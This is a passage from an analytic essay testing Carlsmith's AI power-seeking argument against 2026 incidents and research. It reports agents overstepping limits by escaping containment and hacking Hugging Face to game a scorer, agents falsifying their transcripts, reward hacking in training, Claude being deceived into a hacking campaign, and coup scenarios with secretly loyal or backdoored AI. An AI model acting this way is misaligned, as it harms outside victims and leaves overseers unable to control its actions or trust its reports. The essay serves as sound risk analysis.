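Errors in AI-run safety research could do harm less directly. Suppose agents do most of the testing of new AI systems, and a shared blind spot leads them to pass a dangerous one as safe. Their mistake would remove the correction that the objection relies on. A second agent running on the same model might repeat the error when asked to check it. If the approved system then sought power and permanently disempowered humanity, the catastrophe could fit Carlsmith's six premises, and the honest mistake would explain why people deployed the system. Anyone adding up the risks should count that catastrophe once, as power-seeking. The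 nuclear launch would need its own estimate, which would depend heavily on how much authority governments give to machines.

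## Reckless agents that do not want lasting power

In August 2026 an Australian man described what happened when he asked an AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, reserved places weeks before bookings opened and removed a person who was ahead of him. According to The Indian Express, he had not authorised it to use any means necessary. Nothing suggests that the agent wanted control of the gym's bookings for any purpose beyond moving him up the list.

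A reckless agent knows of a limit, or could know of it, and crosses it to finish a task or get a good score. Once the task is over, it has no use for the power it gained. For example, an agent might interfere with other people's bookings while carrying out a task. Its user may never have told it to leave those bookings alone, but it could have worked out that they were off limits.

One way to tell recklessness from an honest mistake would be to correct the agent's beliefs. A mistaken agent would then stop, as one model did in Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations when it found evidence that its target was real. A reckless agent already knows enough to stop and carries on. Cancelling the task would help tell recklessness from long-term scheming, because only a schemer, which hides its aims until it can act on them, would still have a reason to keep what it had taken. Investigators can rarely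 run either test after a real incident, so they have to rely on what the agents did and wrote at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents without some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities.

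Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw can't be exploited in 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they shared an internal service for installing software, and some of them found a way to leave messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave the three researchers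 about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents had written out as they worked.

The agents solved their original problem within hours by working out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check. As Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

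The search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that users had exposed online. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

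Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until a week later. It had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service to pass messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

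### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, so the counts for each motive overlap.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
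| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions, describing the agents as cheating by looking for answers online. An agent that only wants an answer is finished when it has one. Wanting to control how its work is judged is closer to what Carlsmith worries about, because the agent is then trying to gain influence over the people or systems that oversee it.

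These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the attack, did most of the sorting, and the human investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which may have made those agents' motives look better than they were.

The evidence that the agents knew they were crossing a limit is stronger. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many wrote that it was not. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for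 access because it considered this social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did.

This fits the first half of the definition of recklessness. It is harder to settle whether the agents had any use for power afterwards. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

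### Does it count as misaligned power-seeking?

Carlsmith's 2021 report lists escape from containment and unauthorised access to resources among possible warning shots, meaning early, smaller cases of misaligned power-seeking that might frighten people into acting. The agents both escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to resources. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one we get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

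The incident arguably falls outside the power-seeking argument because the agents wanted access only as a means to a score. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents waited or posted on the message board that a login no longer worked. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people.

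The access that agents gained could outlast their own runs. During its clean-up, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also built tools that they would never use themselves but that the rest of the group could use. An individual agent may have had no use for power after its run ended, but the power it had gained could still be useful to the next agent.

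Carlsmith's definition sets no minimum for how long an agent must want power, so unauthorised access can count even if the agent wants it only briefly. The Hugging Face incident therefore fits the definition, although it caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. The gym agent probably fits too, which shows how little power the definition requires. Duration does matter for premise 5, because power that agents give up after each task is less likely to add up to permanent disempowerment.

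### How often agents overstep

A single incident can't show how common this behaviour is, especially one that involved tens of thousands of runs, impossible tasks and a model trained to be unusually persistent. In tests in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. All 19 occurred in just 10 runs (about 8%), so an agent that overstepped once often did so again.

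In September AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

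The test counted completed attacks, so a model that tried and failed would score lower than an equally reckless model that succeeded. Astra's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it is more than four times as willing to overstep. Still, victims would care about completed attacks. If models become more capable and stay just as willing to cross limits, we should expect more harm from recklessness.

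OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This supports Carlsmith's doubt, under premise 3, that unsafe systems would often look attractive enough to deploy. Recklessness is easier to spot in tests than a plan that an agent hides until after release, and a company that spots recklessness can decide not to sell the product.

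Instructions may also help. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If this holds up, much of the behaviour depends on the setting rather than on a fixed drive for power. But OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about its products, and even with a hundredfold reduction, some attacks would still occur if enough agents were running.

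### Thorstad's ladder

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they discuss instrumental convergence. Each is harder to establish than the one before it:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
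- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

Carlsmith's last two premises depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad accepts that AI agents will probably be misaligned to some degree, but even a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned. The argument requires much worse misalignment. An agent might care far too little about human disempowerment, which he calls *catastrophic underweighting*, or it might care so much about another goal that achieving it would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity, which he calls *rapid swamping*.

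Thorstad doesn't think formal results close the gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a simplified model, an agent's best choice is to keep more options open under most ways of shuffling its rewards among the possible outcomes. Being shut down leaves an agent with only one option, so the best choice will usually be to avoid it. Thorstad replies that we learn little about the agent developers actually train by shuffling its rewards. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think it is just luck that his values aren't reversed. He adds that if a large network of harmless states replaced the "off" state, the same reasoning would imply that agents would go there and stay.

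The 2026 incidents are useful because they involve trained agents rather than shuffled rewards. The Hugging Face agents pursued credentials, infrastructure and administrator access to reach other goals. This is direct evidence for Goal Pursuit, as are the simulated attacks by Astra and Sol. The evidence is limited because Goal Pursuit concerns a wide range of agents, and most of these cases involve one company's models in security tests. The gym agent is a weaker example from ordinary life.

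None of the incidents is an example of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. At most, the Hugging Face agents showed a small version of rapid swamping, in which a test score outweighed another company's security. Nobody knows how much more harm they would have done for a score. The few refusals suggest that at least some of the agents had limits, which supports Thorstad's point about agents with several goals.

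The incident is harder to reconcile with the reassurance he takes from GPT-4o's moral reasoning. The Hugging Face agents could also explain what was wrong with their plan, and some did, but explaining it seldom changed what they did next.

### Agents that chase the score

Researchers have long known that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards, a problem called reward hacking. In one example that Thorstad cites, developers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any dry tomatoes. Thorstad argues that language models understand what people want well enough to be much less prone to reward hacking.

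OpenAI's review of its training suggests that understanding isn't enough. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the page had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the timestamp and was also rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

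These agents only had to learn that going around an obstacle often earns reward, which doesn't require wanting power. It isn't clear what an agent trained this way ends up wanting. It may want to complete the task or get a high score, or it may want neither and simply repeat behavior that earned reward in the past.

The Hugging Face transcripts are evidence against the simplest version, in which each agent wants only a high score for itself. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to cheat. Wijk and colleagues quote one that reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they often had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help. OpenAI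 had trained the research model to work with other agents, and it may have kept doing so in a setting where nobody wanted it to.

Whether a score-seeking agent would hold on to power also depends on which scores it cares about. An agent that cares about one score has a reason to interfere with the scorer until the result is in. One that cares about all its future scores has a reason to keep control of the scorer and stop people from changing it back. The second kind could be dangerous in the way Carlsmith describes, even though its objective seems equally trivial. A developer who sees an agent tamper with a test may not be able to tell which kind it is.

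### Could recklessness be catastrophic?

A reckless agent could cause a catastrophe without Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if its task let it do something irreversible. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to finish an experiment on a dangerous virus by a deadline, and the agent overrides a containment rule that would have delayed it. The agent wants nothing beyond meeting the deadline, but the virus can spread long after the task is over. As with honest mistakes, the size of the harm depends on what people let the agent control. But a reckless agent may also get control of things that nobody meant to give it, so limiting its permissions protects less reliably.

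The harm can also grow when a task has no end. If a company tells an agent to keep a service running, any power that helps with the task stays useful indefinitely. An agent that took over backup systems to meet this goal, and stopped engineers from taking them back, would behave much like an agent that wanted lasting power. Carlsmith's argument would then cover the case, even if the agent had started with only an uptime target.

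Reckless agents are often conspicuous, which is the main reason to doubt that recklessness would end in existential catastrophe. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the internal software service that it crashed on 4 July, which led the company to investigate. An agent that doesn't care about staying hidden gives people many chances to stop it, but people have to take them. OpenAI closed one weakness and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

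Developers could also make recklessness harder to see by trying to remove it. If training punishes an agent only when someone catches it breaking a rule, the agent may learn to follow the rule, or it may learn to avoid being caught. The Hugging Face agents already showed early signs of trying to avoid being caught. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of them were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7% falsified small parts of them, mostly as tests. They were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the people at OpenAI, but the same skills would work on both.

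## Human misuse carried out by autonomous agents

In misuse, a person wants the harm and an AI system carries it out. That person might be a thief, a spy, a terrorist or an engineer building an illegal weapon. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not misuse in this sense, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Officials who use AI to seize control of their own state are a different case, because they start with power that outsiders lack.

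Misuse doesn't depend on premises 3 and 4 of Carlsmith's argument, which concern systems that seek power because of problems with their objectives. Suppose developers solved those problems and every AI system did exactly what its user asked. A user who asked for help making a deadly virus would get it, unless the developer had trained the system to refuse and nobody had undone that training. Even if the virus killed everyone, premise 5 would be false, because it covers only power-seeking by misaligned AI systems.

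Cases are harder to classify when a system helps with something its developer has forbidden. An agent that helps because it believes a criminal's lies is only mistaken, but if an agent recognises the crime and helps anyway, its designers could reasonably call that a problem with its objectives. Any passwords it steals are also a form of power, so Carlsmith's definition might cover its behaviour. But the agent would be collecting them for its user and would have no reason to continue if the user told it to stop.

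### Does the AI have to be an agent?

A person can supply two of the three properties that define an APS system. An AI system might outperform the best human experts at hacking and engineering but make no plans and not understand how power would help it. Someone who does understand could draw up a plan, give the system one step at a time, and decide when to act and when to hide. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, carried out its makers' plans and had no goals or plans of its own.

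The same change works for Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. In the new version, the system excels only at making things, and its owner uses it to gain power and protects it from interference. Nearly everyone else still ends up dead or powerless. If AI systems become highly capable before they become good planners, this could happen sooner than the catastrophe Carlsmith describes.

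One objection is that the person and the AI system together have all three properties. Carlsmith already lets several programs count as one system, so a program and a person might count as one too. Misuse would then fall under the route he describes, with a person as one component of the system.

A defender of the argument can reply that the human component changes what people can do about the danger:

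- Police, laws and limits on access can stop a person, whereas a misaligned system has to be made safe by technical work.
- The person and the AI system have to communicate, which may leave traces for investigators.
- A person can direct only so many systems at once.

These are good reasons to treat misuse as a different policy problem, but they don't answer the objection, because a combined system could be easier to detect and still be an APS system.

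Even if the combination of person and AI system meets the APS definition, premise 4 also requires a problem with an AI system's objectives. In misuse, the harmful aim belongs to the person, and the AI system may be working exactly as intended. The argument therefore doesn't cover such cases, and it still wouldn't if the AI system did all the planning.

The agents of 2026 can work towards a goal for days and do much of the planning themselves, so the idea of a brilliant system that can't plan fits them less well than it fits an early chatbot. A person who wants to misuse an agent may now need to supply little more than a target.

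### What autonomy adds

Large crimes usually require skilled accomplices, who can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Suppose each accomplice has a 20% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. A plot with ten accomplices stays secret about 11% of the time, but one with two stays secret 64% of the time. If agents replaced eight of the ten accomplices, the plot would be about six times as likely to stay secret, even if the agents were no better at the work.

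Some criminals already use AI in place of skills they lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude instead of human software engineers on its guided-weapons programmes. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed.

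Agents also let a few people attack many targets at once. After breaking into one software company, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such operations are. It separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. That figure excludes anyone Anthropic didn't catch and everyone who used another developer's models.

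### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of human misuse carried out by autonomous agents is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

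The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless. Claude may have helped them because it was deceived.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work without human help. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a system, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, it spent two to six hours collecting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on review. At the middle of these ranges, the agent worked for 20 to 25 minutes per minute of human review.

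Several outside experts doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that it looked like a hybrid, with AI organising the work under human direction. She thought existing software could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI, found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was worried by how much of the organising the AI did.

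Outsiders also had little evidence to check. Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* quotes a complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack.

The percentage is also hard to interpret because Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests. This kind of measure gives little weight to a decision that takes seconds, such as choosing a target, even though the attack depends on it.

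Humans chose the campaign's aim, so it falls outside premise 4 whatever share of the work the agents did. That share matters more for how much harm one group can do. If human labour limits the number of operations, the same people can run twice as many when agents do half the work, five times as many at 80%, and ten times as many at 90%.

Errors reduce that gain. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It presented invalid logins as working and public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

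By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working among criminals and lone individuals, though people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one espionage operation that the company linked to Russia, agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Some outside support for this account comes from a Microsoft report, published in July, on the method the group used to reach hotel guests.

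### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hacking suits autonomous agents because nearly all of it happens on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and good advice from an AI system may not make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do biology lab work. They randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use both the internet and leading AI models, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

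The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

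The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both groups did much worse. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial may also underestimate what a determined person could do with AI today. The models date from mid-2025, and participants who used them more did not do better on the one task where the researchers checked this, which may mean that they didn't know how to use them well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, the researchers provided a working laboratory and separated the process into tasks, so success in the trial would not show that someone could complete a whole project alone.

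### Experts and new weapons

Experts can spot bad advice and already have practical skills, so they may gain more from AI than novices do. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a *new* weapon capable of catastrophic harm.

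In its *System Card* (June 2026), Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and materially increase an expert team's chances of success.

The strongest evidence that the model was close to CB-2 came from an exercise about protecting crops. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three pairs had a plant disease specialist, and three had a biologist from another field. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but the pairs had only 16 hours.

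With so few pairs, differences between individuals could explain the ranking. The exercise also tested planning, and nobody had to make the plans work in a laboratory.

Other tests suggested that the model did not meet CB-2. Five teams used the model to develop catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Reviewers found that the model mostly recombined published knowledge and sometimes went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from new weapons was low but higher than for any of its previous models.

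In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement about the newer Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the judgement depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations. These tests are expensive to run with many people, so their results are less certain near a threshold.

Developers also have to work out what a user intends. Anthropic found five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support either medicine or weapons, and it did not claim that any of them meant harm. Some of the people involved may not have known what their work was for, as in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Misuse depends on a person's aim, so it can be as hard to identify as a faulty objective in an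 AI system.

When in doubt, a developer can restrict all users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. This also kept legitimate researchers from using it for their work.

### Could misuse be existential?

Most misuse falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Theft and espionage can badly hurt their victims, but the rest of the world carries on. Of the cases above, a deliberately released disease is the most likely to cause such a catastrophe, because it could spread far beyond its point of release.

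Even so, ending humanity's future would be much harder than causing a terrible pandemic. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in remote places and people who isolate themselves once they hear about it. Governments would look for treatments and vaccines, and AI could help them. If a disease killed billions of people but left a large population with most of its knowledge, the survivors might rebuild. The attack would then be a catastrophe of unprecedented scale, but probably not an existential one.

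Motives matter too, since criminals generally want money, and a government that released an uncontrollable disease would endanger its own population. According to Anthropic, US intelligence agencies think several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. These states have far more resources than a lone terrorist, but much less reason to want everyone dead. A weapon could also escape by accident, without anyone wanting that outcome, though it would still have to overcome the same defences.

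The argument from defence and recovery is weaker against misuse than against honest mistakes, because a human attacker can respond to attempts at correction. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers hidden access to Claude, including for work to make a virus more dangerous. The operator was back within days and later changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

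Defenders can use the same AI abilities, as Anthropic argues, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 attack. But defenders have to protect many places, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Police can arrest an attacker and a developer can close an account, but a developer can't withdraw a model that attackers already run on their own computers.

On present evidence, destructive misuse is much more likely to be catastrophic than existential. For an existential outcome, people able to cause it would have to want it or be willing to risk it, and both defence and recovery would have to fail. For now, mainly well-resourced expert teams have the ability, while isolated individuals or small groups seem more likely to want to kill everyone. The risk would grow if AI let those individuals do what now takes a team. The biology trial found no clear sign of that, but it tested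 models about a year older than Mythos 5.

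## Human power grabs with obedient AI

Few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of them already run governments, armies or AI companies. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group that uses AI in place of human supporters. The official who orders the grid agent to cut off opposition districts attempts something similar on a small scale. If people still ran the grid, the official would first have to persuade, bribe or frighten them.

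In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how someone could use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are most likely to attempt one. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting much less than control of a country.

### Why rulers need other people

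Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers have often refused to take part in coups.

A coup doesn't need everyone's support. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson borrows an explanation from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing victory. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes more believable. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, because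 no unit knows what the rest will do.

A head of state can also carry out an executive coup, gradually removing the limits on their own power by filling the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020.

Coup leaders still need people's cooperation after they seize power. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and other workers, a government like that could replace anyone who refused to cooperate, and a general strike would do it little harm.

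AI could also make it easier to stage a coup with only a minority of a military's forces. Davidson thinks 10% of a military's AI systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Training military AI to stay neutral might therefore not prevent a coup.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. It would also be plentiful. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have the computing power to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI did as much work as a person with the same amount of computation, the company could run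 the equivalent of between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) people. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even a million expert workers would be a great many for one person to command.

Such a workforce could be *singularly loyal*, obeying one person or a small group above everything else. A head of state might not need to hide this loyalty. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that rushes to deploy military robots because it fears a rival. The developers train the robots to follow the law and to obey the head of state, but nobody makes clear which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Davidson thinks current US law might even allow robots that simply obey the president as commander-in-chief, though he considers this contrary to the Constitution's intent.

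It is hard to specify what AI systems should do instead of simply obeying orders. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what is legal. An AI system may also have too little information to judge, or the person giving the orders may feed it false information.

A company executive has no authority over an army, so to seize power with one he would probably need AI systems with *secret loyalties*, which appear to serve their users while working for someone else. Suppose a company has replaced most of its researchers with AI, and its chief executive tells these systems, without any other human knowing, to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal to him too, and eventually the government buys the company's systems for its army. A secret loyalty is more flexible than a backdoor, which makes a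 model misbehave only when it receives some rare input.

Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson describes further obstacles for a company that tries to build hidden loyalties into military AI. Someone could run a new test on a stored copy of the model years later and expose the plot. An army would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than copies of one model, and the company would have to keep control of them all while military staff checked the designs. A president who openly demands loyal robots does not need to hide their loyalty.

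A small group could also gain *exclusive access* to the most capable systems. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might improve its models much faster than its rivals improve theirs. Its executives, or government officials, could then keep the best models for themselves on security grounds. They could use these models to hack into the army's robots, or to design and build weapons in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm. They could also ask the models for advice on winning elections, making alliances and exploiting legal loopholes. Davidson thinks the most obvious use would be finding out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government, so exclusive access makes the other two risk factors more likely.

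### Preventing a coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against coups into their contracts with governments and into model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI system. AI systems working for a government would also have to avoid serving a political party's interests, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup.

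To enforce these rules, several independent teams would try to get the models to help with a coup. Auditors would search for hidden goals, with access to each model's internal workings, training data and code. Developers would divide the work of building a model among separate teams. Davidson adds that the people who shape the model's goals should not be able to see the tests for secret loyalties, because they could then train the model to pass them.

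Governments would also buy military AI from more than one company. In an example Davidson gives, one company's model controls a robot and another company's model can shut it down, so a secret loyalty in the first model would not be enough for a power grab.

A powerful leader could remove many of these protections before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't change the terms of a contract by itself, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. This reply is more reassuring about opportunists than about a determined, popular president, who could pressure the other party to the contract to renegotiate.

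Filan also worries that AI systems that always upheld the law could make countries too stable. The United States, for example, exists because British colonists broke the law. Davidson agrees that this could be a problem. If California tried to secede illegally, an automated army's response would depend on how its developers had built it, even if they had never considered such a case.

### A parallel argument in six premises

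*AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power*, a forum post announcing a report on the subject, compares these coups with AI takeover. Both start with superhuman AI. In a takeover, misaligned AI seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup, the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it.

Giving the coup argument six premises, like Carlsmith's, makes the two easier to compare. In both, each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

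| Premise of the coup argument | Nearest premise in Carlsmith | Shared, replaced or new? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI surpasses top experts at the skills needed to seize power | 1 | Mostly shared, though the AI needs wider abilities and may need less planning of its own |
| 2. A small group controls this AI | 2 | New, because strong incentives to deploy AI don't settle who controls it |
| 3. The AI obeys the group, openly or secretly, even against the law | 3 | Replaced, because AI that follows its controller's wishes is now the danger |
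| 4. Someone in the group tries to seize power | 4 | Replaced, because the motive is human |
| 5. Other people and institutions fail to stop them | 5 | Partly shared, but they face a human opponent |
| 6. The result is lasting and an existential catastrophe | 5 and 6 | Partly shared, but a human is in charge |

Evidence of rapid AI progress supports premise 1 of both arguments. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, showed that agents can break into a well-defended company, but running an army is much harder.

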